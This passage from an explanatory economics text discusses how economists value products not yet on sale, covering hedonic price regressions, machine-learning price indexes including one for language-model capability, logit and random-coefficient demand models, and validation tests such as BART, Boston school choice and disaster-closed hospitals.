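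Even with the logarithmic formula, the economist can calculate an exact taste weight only if laptops come in every memory size. If the only choices are 8, 16 and 32 gigabytes, the student's purchase of 16 shows that doubling her memory from 8 gigabytes was worth at least $160 to her, and doubling it again was worth at most $320. Under this formula every doubling has the same value, so going from 16 to 32 gigabytes is worth between $160 and $320 to her. Benkard and Bajari show that such ranges shrink as the number of products grows. But more products do not help the economist choose between formulas for amounts that nobody has yet been able to buy.

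### Prices for absent products

Benkard and Bajari warn that the price function "does not tell what the price of a good would be" if the good is not already on the market. The function describes an equilibrium among existing products. When a new product enters, the prices of all the others generally change, and so does the function.

In the laptop example, the formula gave $1,096 for the 32-gigabyte model, but the maker charged $1,000. If the 16-gigabyte model had stayed on sale at $776, the two prices would have implied that memory cost $14 per gigabyte instead of $20. Rivals selling laptops with a lot of memory would probably have had to cut their prices too. Adding one more shirt to a market with thousands may change the price function so little that the effect can be ignored. The effect is likely to be large for a product that many people would switch to, and those are the products whose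 value economists most want to predict.

A change in costs or tastes will shift the price function even when no product enters, and so can a firm's takeover of a competitor's product. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore treat the estimated price of a characteristic as a market outcome, which generally differs from the value consumers place on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics goes further and tells the public that its regressions "determine the value of the utility" that people derive from each characteristic. Rosen's theory supports this only for small changes around what each person already buys. If memory makers agreed to double their prices, the implicit price of a gigabyte would rise even though nobody liked memory more. Buyers would choose laptops with less memory, and the new implicit price would measure their marginal value at those smaller amounts.

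A forecaster who wants to estimate a new product's value to its buyers, rather than its price, therefore also needs a model of demand.

### How statistical agencies use hedonic prices

The agency that compiles a price index usually compares products already on sale, so it can avoid much of the forecasting problem. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed hedonic adjustments for most clothing and footwear, large kitchen appliances, televisions, phones and internet access. Most other items, including all food, had no quality adjustment. Ehrlich and colleagues put the share of goods with hedonic adjustment at about 7.5 percent. For personal computers and cars, the bureau instead adjusts prices by the cost of the change, for example when an optional feature of a car becomes standard.

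Hedonic adjustment can raise measured inflation as well as lower it, and Ehrlich and colleagues note that it has generally raised it for clothing. Shops often sell off one season's clothes at a discount before the next season's arrive at full price. If an analyst treated the whole price increase between seasons as better quality, the index would record the discounts but not the return to full price.

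Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) showed a pattern like the one in the laptop example, in which average notebook computer prices rose because buyers moved to higher-quality models. In slides on the same subject, Rodriguez (2026) reports that quality grew faster than quality-adjusted prices fell. A retailer who looked only at the average selling price would have seen inflation even though a given set of characteristics was getting cheaper.

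### Machine-learning versions

Traditional hedonic regression requires experts to decide which characteristics matter and to record them for every product. Bajari and colleagues automated this for clothes that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2018. They used one neural network to turn each product's title and description into numbers and another to do so for its picture. A third network condensed these into 256 numbers per product and predicted the product's price in each month.

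They trained and tuned the system on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the other 20 percent. On these held-out products, it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 30 to 45 percent for a linear regression on basic catalogue categories. Its accuracy declined over the period, possibly because Amazon was selling more products of more kinds. Some errors were large. The system predicted about $300 for a designer dress that was on offer at around $2,400, although the dress had sold for between $206 and $2,800, with an average listed price of $464.

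These results are good evidence that characteristics account for most price differences between clothes. They are weaker evidence about new goods, because the held-out clothes were on sale in the same months as the clothes in the training data, so the prices from which the system learned already reflected the held-out clothes' effect on the market. We can also learn little about preferences from the system, because the 256 numbers have no names. Bajari and colleagues say that explaining a price difference in terms of recognizable characteristics is an unsolved problem.

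With these predictions, they estimated that clothing prices at Amazon fell by 0.98 percent a year, while the official index for clothing fell by 0.31 percent. The choice of index formula made a larger difference. Linking the same predicted prices month by month, instead of year by year, gave a fall of 5.27 percent a year. They consider this implausible because small errors build up over many links.

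Ehrlich and colleagues applied similar methods to groceries, using only abbreviated product descriptions from shops' records. For held-out foods, their system accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in price levels, such as the difference in price between two coffees, but only about 20 percent of the variation in price changes over time.

They also studied five other product groups, including headphones and memory cards, for which they had detailed lists of characteristics. For memory cards, the hedonic index fell by 20.1 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, compared with 16.9 percent for a similar index that followed only products on sale in consecutive quarters. Products came and went quickly, but new characteristics were very rare. In three of the five groups, including memory cards, almost none appeared in the whole period. Most new products combined existing characteristics in new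 ways or offered new levels of them, such as cards with more memory or higher speed.

To see whether these new levels distorted the index, Ehrlich and colleagues removed every new memory card whose size or speed was outside the existing range. This excluded about half of the new cards, but the index still fell by 20.1 percent a year. The result suggests that the new levels did not distort the index much, but it does not closely test the predicted values of those cards, because products in their first quarter make up only a small share of sales.

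Another of their checks shows that a reliable index may depend little on having the right list of characteristics. Leaving memory size out of the regression for memory cards hardly changed the result. Their method, taken from Tim Erickson and Pakes, compares each product's earlier price with the price predicted from its recorded characteristics. The gap serves as a rough measure of *unobserved characteristics*, which buyers see but the researcher's data omit. Cards with more memory had higher earlier prices, so the gap made up for much of the missing information. Products that have just entered the market have no earlier price, so Ehrlich and colleagues assumed that the gap for these products was zero on average. Two other assumptions gave similar results.

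Artificial intelligence services are harder to measure because they have no simple equivalent of memory size. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimated a single capability score for each language model from its results on many public tests. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, while methods that follow each model's own price showed a fall of only about 7 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices.

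The 40 percent figure depends heavily on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But under two of the three ways of allowing for errors in the scores, the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51. For comparison, the main estimate of 40 percent a year is a fall of 0.51 in the logarithm of price. A hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, and two scales can rank the models almost identically but disagree about the distances between them.

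## How do demand models value a product that is not yet on sale?

A hedonic price function describes prices in an existing market. Economists model the choices of individual buyers to forecast how many people will buy a new product and what it will be worth to them. In a *discrete choice model*, each person picks one product from a list or buys nothing. The economist estimates taste weights from choices among existing products, adds the new product to the list, and calculates what people would choose.

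### The logit model

In the simplest version, a person's utility from a product is

utility = (taste weights × characteristics) + product-specific taste

The part in brackets is the same for everyone. The *product-specific taste* is a random term for a person's liking of a product that its characteristics do not explain. One commuter enjoys driving, for example, and another feels sick on buses. The economist can't observe these likings, so he assumes a statistical distribution for them and treats each person's taste for each product as independent of all the others. If he chooses what statisticians call a type 1 extreme value distribution, he has a *logit* model, in which market shares follow a short formula. Writing v for the part of utility that comes from characteristics,

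share of a product = e^v for that product ÷ the sum of e^v over all products

The logit model appealed to economists because it has far fewer numbers to estimate, as Nevo (2000) explains in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*. A system of demand equations for 100 products has at least 10,000 numbers to estimate, because each equation includes all 100 prices. A logit model needs only one taste weight for each characteristic, however many products there are.

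Suppose commuters in a town can take a bus, which needs 50 minutes and costs $1, or drive, which takes 25 minutes and costs $5. From their past choices, an economist has estimated a taste weight of −0.05 for each minute and −0.4 for each dollar. A minute saved is therefore worth 12.5 cents to them. The two options have these values of v:

bus: −0.05 × 50 − 0.4 × 1 = −2.90

car: −0.05 × 25 − 0.4 × 5 = −3.25

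Since e^−2.90 is 0.055 and e^−3.25 is 0.039, the formula gives the bus 59 percent of commuters and the car 41 percent.

The town now plans a train that will take 30 minutes and cost $2. Its v is −2.30, so e^v is 0.100. The model predicts that 52 percent of commuters will take the train, 28 percent the bus and 20 percent the car.

The economist can also put a value on the train. In a logit model, the average gain from a new option is the logarithm of the ratio of the new sum of e^v to the old sum, divided by the taste weight for money to convert it into dollars. The sum rises from 0.0938 to 0.1940, so the gain is ln(0.1940 ÷ 0.0938) ÷ 0.4, or about $1.82 per trip. This is an average over all commuters, including those who never take the train.

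### Red buses and blue buses

Before the train opened, there were about 1.4 bus riders for every driver. The forecast keeps that ratio because the formula makes the ratio of two products' shares depend only on their own values of v. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It means that any new product takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one.

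The standard example against the logit formula uses buses of different colors. Suppose all the town's buses are red and, instead of building a train, the bus company adds a blue bus with the same route, travel time and fare. Bus riders who don't care about color should split between the two buses, and the 41 percent of commuters who drive should keep driving. But the formula predicts that 37 percent will take each bus and only 26 percent will drive. It also implies that the blue bus is worth $1.15 per trip to the average commuter, more than the fare.

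The mistake comes from treating product-specific tastes as independent. If a woman drives because she dislikes buses, the model still assigns her a random taste for the blue bus, unrelated to her taste for the red one. With enough drivers, some will be assigned a taste strong enough to make them switch.

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, trace this criticism back to Debreu in 1960 and illustrate it with cars. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes had equal market shares, the model would predict that a rise in the price of a BMW increases demand for both equally. But most people who give up on a BMW would presumably look for another large car. The same problem arises with other distributions of product-specific tastes, as long as those tastes are independent and everyone has the same taste weights.

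### Tastes that differ between people

Berry and colleagues let taste weights vary from person to person. A buyer's weight for size, for example, is the population average plus a personal deviation. People who buy a large car therefore tend to like size, so if its price goes up they mostly switch to other large cars. Economists call this a *random-coefficient* logit model. Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, describe such demand systems as a "workhorse" for studying mergers and the value of new goods.

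This change greatly alters the predicted effect of the blue bus. Suppose 58 percent of commuters are frugal, with taste weights of −0.05 per minute and −1 per dollar, and 42 percent are hurried, with weights of −0.15 and −0.4. Applying the logit formula to each group and adding the results again puts 59 percent of commuters on the bus and 41 percent in cars. When the blue bus arrives, the predicted share of drivers falls to 36 percent, compared with 26 percent in the plain model. This is closer to the right answer of 41 percent, but too low because the model still gives each commuter a fresh random draw for the blue bus.

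The two models give almost the same forecast for the train. The model with two groups predicts 53 percent for the train, 30 for the bus and 17 for the car. Two models can therefore fit the same past choices and give similar forecasts for one new product but different forecasts for another.

To choose between them, an economist needs to see what people buy when different sets of products are on sale. Petrin's *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002) gives an example with three cars that differ only in interior space. Two are roomy, one is cramped, and each has a third of the market. In another town, only one of the roomy cars and the cramped car are on sale. If the roomy car has two-thirds of that market, buyers evidently care about space and differ in how much they want. If the two cars split the market evenly, there is no sign that tastes for space differ.

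Berry and colleagues also gave every car an unobserved characteristic, which represents qualities such as style, prestige and reputation. Without it, only chance could explain why a car sold better or worse than its listed characteristics implied, and chance explains very little when there are millions of buyers.

The unobserved characteristic can make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose two cars have identical specifications, but one is better looking and costs $2,000 more. If both sell equally well, an economist who knows nothing about their looks will conclude that buyers hardly mind paying the extra $2,000. The economist can correct this with an *instrument*, a variable that is related to a car's price but not to its unobserved appeal. Berry and colleagues used the characteristics of the other cars on the market, because a car with many close rivals has to sell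 at a low markup whatever it looks like.

For any trial set of taste weights, exactly one set of unobserved characteristics makes the predicted market shares equal the actual ones. Berry and colleagues calculate these values and then look for the taste weights that leave them unrelated to the instruments. This works only if a car's unobserved appeal is unrelated to its listed characteristics, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It would fail if manufacturers gave their best styling to their most powerful cars. Because the procedure makes the model fit the sales of existing products perfectly, that fit is no evidence that the model will forecast the sales of new ones.

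### Simulating a launch

With these parts, an economist can simulate the launch of a product that does not exist yet:

1. Estimate the average taste weights, how much they vary between people, and the unobserved characteristic of each existing product.
2. Work out what existing products cost to make. If each firm sets its most profitable prices, the demand estimates imply its markups, and price minus markup gives the cost of one more unit. Then estimate how this cost depends on characteristics.
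3. Write down the new product's characteristics, and assume a value for its unobserved characteristic and its cost.
4. Draw several thousand imaginary buyers, taking incomes and family sizes from a household survey and taste weights from the estimated distribution.
5. Find a set of prices, for old products and new, at which no firm could earn more by changing its own.
6. Calculate how likely each imaginary buyer is to choose each product at those prices, and add up the results to get market shares.
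7. Take the new product away, solve for prices again, and calculate each buyer's compensating variation.

The price step predicts the price of a product not yet on sale, which a hedonic price function cannot do. But Berry and colleagues caution that there may be more than one set of prices at which no firm wants to change its own price, and then it is unclear which set to use.

Step 3 depends most on guesswork, because economists infer a product's unobserved characteristic from its sales, and a new product has none. In the commuting example, the forecast of 52 percent assumed that the train had no unobserved advantages or drawbacks. If crowding makes the train worse by the equivalent of $2.50, its share under the plain logit formula is 28 percent. If comfortable seats make it better by the same amount, its share is 74 percent.

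### A taste for the product itself

Valuing the new product also requires product-specific tastes. Berry and Pakes explain these using Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff's 1991 suggestion that the random term can be treated as a taste for an extra characteristic that only one product has, namely being that product. A market with 50 products then has 50 extra characteristics, and a new product adds another.

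Part of Lancaster's complaint applies again here, because a product-specific taste is unknown, like the value Ana would place on radio. The model fills it in by assuming that people's tastes for the new product have the same distribution as their tastes for the old ones, but their past choices do not show that this is true.

The assumption also implies that the value of variety has no limit. In the plain logit model of the commuting example, going from one bus to 10 identical buses in different colors is worth $4.59 per trip to the average commuter. With 100 colors the gain is $10.20, and each further tenfold increase adds about $5.76. The gain keeps growing because every new product gives each person another random draw, and the highest of many draws keeps rising if the distribution has no upper limit.

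Before their work on computers, Bajari and Benkard (2003) showed in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand* that in almost all the discrete choice models in common use, including those with varying taste weights, someone is willing to buy each product, however high its price. As the number of products in these models grows, the compensating variation for losing all of them tends to infinity for every individual, and the share of utility that comes from observed characteristics tends to zero.

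Daniel Ackerberg and Marc Rysman studied the market for printed phone directories. When they replaced the logit term in their model with a more flexible one, their estimate of the number of competing directories that would be best for society fell from more than ten to five.

Berry and Pakes propose the pure characteristics model, which drops the product-specific taste. People still differ in their taste weights, and each product still has an unobserved characteristic, but two products with the same characteristics and price are equally good for everyone. In the two-group version of the example, all the frugal commuters would take a bus of either color, all the hurried ones would drive, and the blue bus would be worth nothing. The most a buyer can gain from a new product depends on how far its characteristics are from those of existing products. As products fill the available range, the gain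 from each further one shrinks toward zero.

A model without the random term predicts that a product will sell nothing if another is better in every respect and costs less, although such products do sell. Bajari and Benkard found that these models can also make buyers look too sensitive to price. They think this happens because the models assume buyers know about every product. In their view, the random term may be a good way to represent buyers' imperfect information, but economists should then not count the term as a benefit in the usual way.

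The pure model with one unobserved characteristic is at the opposite extreme from a model with a separate taste for each product. Berry and Pakes hope the truth lies between the two.

The choice between a pure characteristics model and one with product-specific tastes matters less for some purposes than the theory suggests. Berry and Pakes tested both on an invented computer market, in which the number of products grew from 75 to 125 over three years while quality rose and prices fell. They generated the data with the pure characteristics model, so they knew that the true gain was $266.10 per person. Their most exact method for the pure model estimated $265.30, and the model with product-specific tastes estimated $259.00, less than 3 percent too low. But the model with product-specific tastes greatly underestimated buyers' sensitivity to price. A 1 percent rise in the price of the cheapest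 computer reduced its sales by 11 percent, but the model predicted a fall of only 1.8 percent.

According to Berry and Pakes, the two versions gave similar gains because both had to match actual sales. The random term made each new computer look more valuable, and the estimates offset this by lowering the computers' average appeal. This correction requires sales figures for the new products. Bajari and Benkard make the related point that estimates can adjust while economists are fitting a model to data, but stay fixed when they use it to study a change in the list of products. A forecast made before launch studies such a change, so the good result in the invented market gives little reassurance about it.

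### The minivan

Petrin's study of the minivan uses real data to show how much the random term can matter. Ford designed a tall, boxy family vehicle with front-wheel drive in the early 1970s, but its managers worried that it would take sales from their station wagons. Chrysler introduced the Dodge Caravan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. Station wagon sales fell from 950,000 in 1984 to 300,000 seven years later.

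Petrin estimated four models using the sales, prices and characteristics of vehicles on the American market from 1981 to 1993. With each model, he calculated the compensating variation for people who bought minivans in 1984. He also split the average into two parts by comparing the minivan with each buyer's second choice. One part comes from the listed characteristics, price and the unobserved characteristic, and the other from the product-specific taste. All amounts are in 1982–84 dollars.

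| Model | Mean compensating variation | Median | Part from listed characteristics | Part from product-specific taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $13,652 | $9,573 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Logit with instruments for price | $7,414 | $5,130 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Varying taste weights, with instruments | $3,171 | $1,217 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Varying taste weights, with instruments and survey data | $1,247 | $783 | $851 | $396 |

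A minivan cost $8,722 on average. If the plain logit model were right, the typical buyer would have been willing to pay more than $22,000, and Chrysler was losing a lot of potential profit by charging so little. The model also implies that buyers strongly disliked the minivan's listed characteristics and bought it because of a very strong personal liking that nothing in the data explains.

These strange figures follow from the logit formula. Most households buy no new vehicle in a given year, and very few bought a minivan. To match these shares, the model must give the minivan a much lower v than the option of buying nothing. In the model, the few households that bought one therefore had extremely high random draws.

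The formula also largely determines the average value. When everyone has the same taste weights, the buyers of any product with a small market share place an average value on it of about one divided by the taste weight for money. The product's characteristics affect how many people buy it but hardly affect this average. Petrin's estimates of the weight were about 0.07 per thousand dollars without instruments and 0.13 with them, which imply average values of roughly $14,000 and $8,000. His first two results would therefore have been about the same for any other vehicle with a small market share.

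Letting taste weights vary brought the mean down to $3,171, but market data alone gave imprecise estimates of the variation. Only six of the 24 demand-side estimates were larger than their standard errors. The model also implied that the average minivan buyer had an income of about $99,000, compared with $39,476 in a government survey of household spending.

Petrin then required the model to match some averages from the survey. The most important were the share of households in each income group that bought a new vehicle, and the average size of the families that bought each type. Minivan buyers' households averaged 3.86 people, compared with 2.58 for all American households. Family size could now explain much of their liking for minivans, and the part of the value that came from the random term fell from $3,991 to $396. The survey included only 120 minivan buyers, but the number of estimates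 larger than their standard errors rose from six to 21. Simulations in *Incorporating Micro Data into Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP* (2023) also suggest that information about buyers can improve such estimates substantially.

Petrin preferred the $1,247 estimate with good reason, because the model behind it implies believable incomes and costs, whereas the plain logit model implies negative production costs for 73 percent of vehicles. Still, the four models' estimates for the same market differ by as much as a factor of eleven, and a forecaster with only market data would have got an estimate of at least $3,171.

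The study also does not show that anyone could have predicted the minivan's value in 1983. Petrin's data included ten years of minivan sales, and his model treated being a minivan as a characteristic with its own taste weights. The $851 in the table therefore partly reflects a taste for minivans that people revealed by buying them. A forecaster in 1983 would have had to work from tastes for size, front-wheel drive and station wagons, and guess whether the new body style added any appeal.

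### A new kind of Cheerios

Hausman valued Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios without using characteristics. He found it hard to see which characteristics would describe the cereal, except perhaps the amounts of apple and cinnamon in it. He had once tried to model people's choices among French champagnes and never found a significant effect of bubbles. Nevo described cereals by their calories, sodium and fiber. But these would hardly distinguish an apple-cinnamon cereal from a honey-nut one, so the unobserved characteristic and the product-specific taste would have to account for most of the difference.

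Hausman instead measured how the sales of each brand responded to its own price and to the prices of its rivals. He used weekly supermarket records from seven metropolitan areas between 1990 and 1992. He sorted cereals into adult, child and family groups, and within each group he let any brand be a close or distant substitute for any other. He estimated a virtual price of $7.14 a pound for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, compared with an actual price of $3.48, and a gain to American consumers of $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per person. When he assumed that all the brands were equally close substitutes, the same kind of error as with the blue bus, the estimated gain was about three times as high.

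Bresnahan doubted that the gain was so large. In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, he called the cereal "surely a 'me, too' product" and asked how the existing cereals could be such poor substitutes for it. He accepted that Hausman had estimated how close the brands were rather than assuming it, but he objected to the instruments used in the estimation.

To separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price, Hausman used prices in other cities. If oats become more expensive, for example, the price of Cheerios rises everywhere, and the response of buyers in Boston shows how price affects demand. This works only if nothing besides costs moves prices in several cities at once. Bresnahan pointed out that a national advertising campaign or a fad could raise both sales and prices across the country, so buyers would seem not to mind the higher prices. The estimated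 demand curve would then be too steep, and the estimated gain from the new cereal too large. Hausman had suggested that shops might set their prices before they know about changes in demand, which would remove the problem, but Bresnahan thought this unlikely for planned advertising.

Hausman and Bresnahan also disagreed about how a launch affects other prices. Hausman reasoned that General Mills could charge more for its older Cheerios once some of the customers it lost would switch to the new kind. This reduced his estimate of the gain from $78.1 million to $66.8 million. Bresnahan objected that Hausman had held the prices of Kellogg and other rivals fixed, when a new competitor would normally push them down. He added that the rise in General Mills' own prices was uncertain, because the older brands also lose sales to the new one, which reduces the benefit of raising their prices. Of Bresnahan's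 two main objections, the one about advertising would lower Hausman's estimate, while the one about rivals' prices would raise it, because lower prices would be a further gain.

Petrin's study of the minivan supports both Hausman and Bresnahan on how a new product affects the prices of existing ones. Petrin let every manufacturer adjust its prices in response to the minivan. In his preferred model, the price of Chrysler's own LeBaron station wagon rose by $297, as Hausman's reasoning would suggest. The prices of several General Motors wagons fell by more than $100, as Bresnahan would have expected. Consumers gained $367 million in 1984, of which $157 million went to people who did not buy a minivan.

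## How accurate have these predictions been?

Petrin valued the minivan using sales from after its launch, so his study did not test a forecast. To test one, an economist has to estimate people's tastes from their choices before a change, predict their choices after it, and compare the predictions with what they actually chose.

Economists have rarely tested these predictions. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, quote a complaint by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke that users of these models seem to favor them "as a matter of principle". Some of the most informative tests concern a railway, a city's schools, six hospitals and a set of vending machines. Only the railway gave people a new option, and it was mostly a new combination of familiar characteristics. In the other cases, people lost familiar options or gained access to existing ones. These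 cases can show whether tastes estimated from one list of options hold for another, but they provide almost no evidence about new characteristics.

### A new railway in San Francisco

In 1970, city planners mostly forecast travel with "gravity models", which assumed that travel between two zones of a city increases with the number of people or jobs in them and decreases with journey time. These models were of little use for predicting who would take a railway that did not exist yet. The economist Daniel McFadden had worked out how to apply the logit model to individual travelers. He wanted to test it on an entirely new form of transport, and the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco.

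In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that his team surveyed travelers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and reinterviewed its respondents in 1975, when BART trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. McFadden attributes this to loose gravity-model calculations and "a dollop of BART boosterism". His team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent.

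The team's other forecasts were less accurate. It predicted that 14.9 percent of commuters would take the bus, but only 12.2 percent did, and it underestimated the share who would drive alone by about four percentage points. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how many BART passengers would get to the station by car or bus. These two mistakes pushed the BART forecast in opposite directions.

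In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), Kenneth Train, who worked on the same project at Berkeley, reported a test in which the mistakes did not cancel. He fitted a logit model to the choices of 771 workers before BART opened, then used it to predict the choices of another sample of workers after the opening. The model predicted almost twice BART's actual share.

| Way of getting to work | McFadden: forecast | McFadden: actual | Train: forecast | Train: actual |
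|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Nearly all of Train's error on BART came from overestimating how many commuters would walk to the station. He predicted 7.5 percent, but only 0.6 percent did, or four people in his sample. The model already included a penalty for walking, with a minute on foot counting for as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus. He predicted that 3.9 percent of commuters would drive to the station, and 5.2 percent did.

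Train considered three explanations, one of which was the red-bus problem. To test it, he tried two other models in which commuters first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and taking public transport, and then choose a particular bus or train. The plain logit model had overestimated the total share of public transport by 37 percent. The other two overestimated it by 35 and 22 percent, so the red-bus problem could account for less than half of the error.

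Another explanation was bad data. Researchers had calculated travel times after the opening by starting from a computer simulation of the bus network that planners expected by 1980. They removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the data from before the opening, although the network had hardly changed. This mistake in the characteristics map would make the forecast for buses too high. It does not explain the error about walking to BART, because planners knew fairly well where the stations would be.

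BART might still have differed from buses in some way the old data could not show. Train first checked whether commuters valued the same characteristic differently on the two systems. For example, they might have minded a minute's walk to BART more than one to a bus stop, because many stations stood among parking lots. He found no significant differences for riding, waiting or walking, using choices made after BART opened.

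Train then looked at the model's constant for each option, which represents the effect of everything the data omit. For his forecast, he had assumed that walking to BART had the same constant as walking to a bus. When he estimated the constant for walking to BART from choices made after it opened, it was significantly lower. He concluded that BART probably had characteristics that no earlier form of transport had, and that these put off people who would have had to walk to it.

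This is the only direct evidence about new characteristics in these tests, and it is weak. The constant includes familiar characteristics that nobody measured, such as the risk of crime on the way, as well as new ones. With only four people walking to BART, Train could not tell which characteristics mattered. When he removed walking to BART from the model, his forecasts for the other ways of using it were nearly exact. He forecast 5.3 percent for those arriving by car, and the actual figure was 5.2 percent. But a forecaster working before BART opened would not have known which option to remove.

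Train called his conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the test with walking times calculated by hand. McFadden's forecast may have been so much closer partly because his data were better. Still, the choice of model and data could evidently double the forecast, so the match between 6.3 and 6.2 percent makes the method look more precise than it was. The logit models correctly predicted that BART would carry fewer commuters than the official forecast, though Train's forecast was less than three percentage points below the official one.

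### School choice in Boston

Pathak and Shi say they were the first economists since BART to publish a choice model's forecasts before a policy change and then check them. They did so in Boston, where families rank the public schools they would like for their children and an algorithm assigns places. The algorithm gives families no reason to misstate their preferences, so their rankings are unusually good evidence of what they want.

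Until 2013, the city had three zones, and a family could apply to any elementary school in its zone or within a mile of its home. From 2014, each family got its own list, based on its address and the official quality ratings, or "tiers", of nearby schools. For the average applicant to K1, the first kindergarten grade, the reform removed 16 options, kept nine and added three.

Pathak and Shi fitted a logit model to earlier school rankings. It included the walking distance to each school, the school's test scores and racial composition, and whether the child had a brother or sister there. It also had a constant for every school, to represent things like safety and reputation. For comparison, they used a simple rule that needs no estimation. It assumes that families put a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then (for children learning English) a suitable language program,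 and rank the remaining schools by tier, and by distance within each tier.

For each of 14 neighborhoods, they forecast a child's chance of getting into a top-tier school, the average distance to school, and the number of children left without a place. The logit model predicted more accurately than the rule for K1. For K2, the following grade, the two were about equally accurate overall, though the rule was slightly more accurate on top-tier places and unassigned children.

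Most of the logit model's error came from predicting the wrong applicants. The number of new applicants fell after several years of growth, more K1 children moved up to K2 than the forecast assumed, and a new language test reduced the number of children eligible for programs for English learners. When Pathak and Shi put the actual applicants into the model, it predicted top-tier places and distances better than the rule in both grades, and it predicted the number of unassigned children about as well as the rule. The rule had done well for K2 because its mistakes about families' choices happened to offset the mistakes about who would apply, much as errors in the parts of the BART forecast offset each other in the total.

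They then estimated the tastes again from the rankings that families submitted after the reform. The new estimates predicted the outcomes hardly any better than the old ones. Some taste weights had changed by statistically significant amounts, but too little to matter for the forecasts. This is good evidence that tastes stayed stable while the options changed, especially because the city had also begun showing families their schools on an online map with the tiers displayed. The simple rule implied that more than half of families would rank a school from the highest tier first, but fewer than 35 percent did.

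However, this result covers only a small change. The forecasts were for one year ahead, and the schools were the same. Only about 10 percent of families' top five choices after the reform were schools they could not have chosen earlier. Even those schools had a constant in the model, estimated from other families' rankings, so no school had to be valued from its listed characteristics alone. The comparison also cannot reveal a fault in the logit formula, because both sets of estimates used it.

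The forecasts were also less certain than they appeared. In a trial run on 2012 and 2013, when the rules did not change, actual outcomes fell inside the model's 95 percent ranges only about 70 percent of the time.

The city mainly wanted to know which of several plans was best. No one can observe the outcomes of the plans it rejected, so Pathak and Shi used the model with the new tastes and actual applicants as their benchmark. They compared the plans in pairs on each outcome and in each neighborhood. Using the old tastes with the actual applicants reversed 5 percent of these comparisons. Using the forecast applicants reversed 16 percent, and using the simple rule reversed nearly a third, while guessing would reverse half. A forecast can therefore be useful for choosing between plans even when its absolute numbers are poor, though Pathak and Shi think Boston might have chosen a different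 plan if it had known who would apply.

### Hospitals closed by disasters

The value of a product depends on what its buyers would do without it, so economists can also test their models by studying what happens when a product disappears. In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied six American hospitals that closed suddenly. An earthquake closed one in the Los Angeles area in 1994, tornadoes closed one in Georgia and one in Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York City in 2012. In each case, the damaged area was small compared with the area the hospital served, so most patients still had their other usual options.

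Raval and colleagues fitted eight demand models to the choices patients made before each disaster. They used the models to predict what share of the closed hospital's patients would go to each of the other hospitals. Economists call this share a *diversion ratio*, and competition authorities use it to judge whether two merging hospitals are close rivals.

All eight models underestimated the large diversion ratios. One of the better models sorted patients into small groups by postcode, age and illness. When a hospital received 20 percent of the displaced patients, this model predicted about 15 percent on average. The gap between the actual and predicted shares grew by 3.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the actual share, and by 4.3 points when Raval and colleagues left out patients who could postpone their treatment.

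The two of the eight models that came closest to Lancaster's approach did worse. They described hospitals only by characteristics such as nursing levels, teaching status and travel time, and allowed different patients to value these differently. The gap for these two models grew by about 6 points for every 10, no better than for a model that ignored all differences between patients and used only each hospital's market share. The more accurate models combined travel time with a separate constant for every hospital, like the one for every school in Boston.

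This comparison matters more for launches than for closures, because economists estimate a hospital's constant from its patients' choices, and a planned hospital has no patients yet. The hospital results suggest that the listed characteristics leave out much of what patients care about.

Part of the error probably came from differences in how much patients dislike traveling. The models predicted too few patients at nearby hospitals and too many at distant ones. When Raval and colleagues let the taste weight for travel time vary between patients who otherwise looked alike, the error shrank by 20 to 25 percent. They had to use choices made after the disasters to set how much the weight varied. To avoid tailoring this amount to each closure, they also set it for each hospital using data from the other closures, and the improvement remained.

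Some of the error may have arisen because doctors changed hospitals. The model predicted that Lenox Hill Hospital in Manhattan would receive 7 percent of the patients displaced from NYU Langone, but it received 20 percent. Many of NYU's doctors had moved there, and 45 percent of the admissions by NYU's regular doctors after the storm were at Lenox Hill. If patients followed their doctors, their tastes may not have changed. Lenox Hill had gained a characteristic they valued, but the model still used an old description of the hospital.

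In *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) used the same closures to compare a logit model with several machine-learning methods. One of these, the random forest, averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each of which sorts patients into groups by traits such as postcode and diagnosis. It has no built-in assumption that patients dislike traveling. The three best methods correctly predicted 46 percent of individual choices after the disasters, compared with 40 percent for the logit model and 29 percent for assigning everyone to the most popular hospital.

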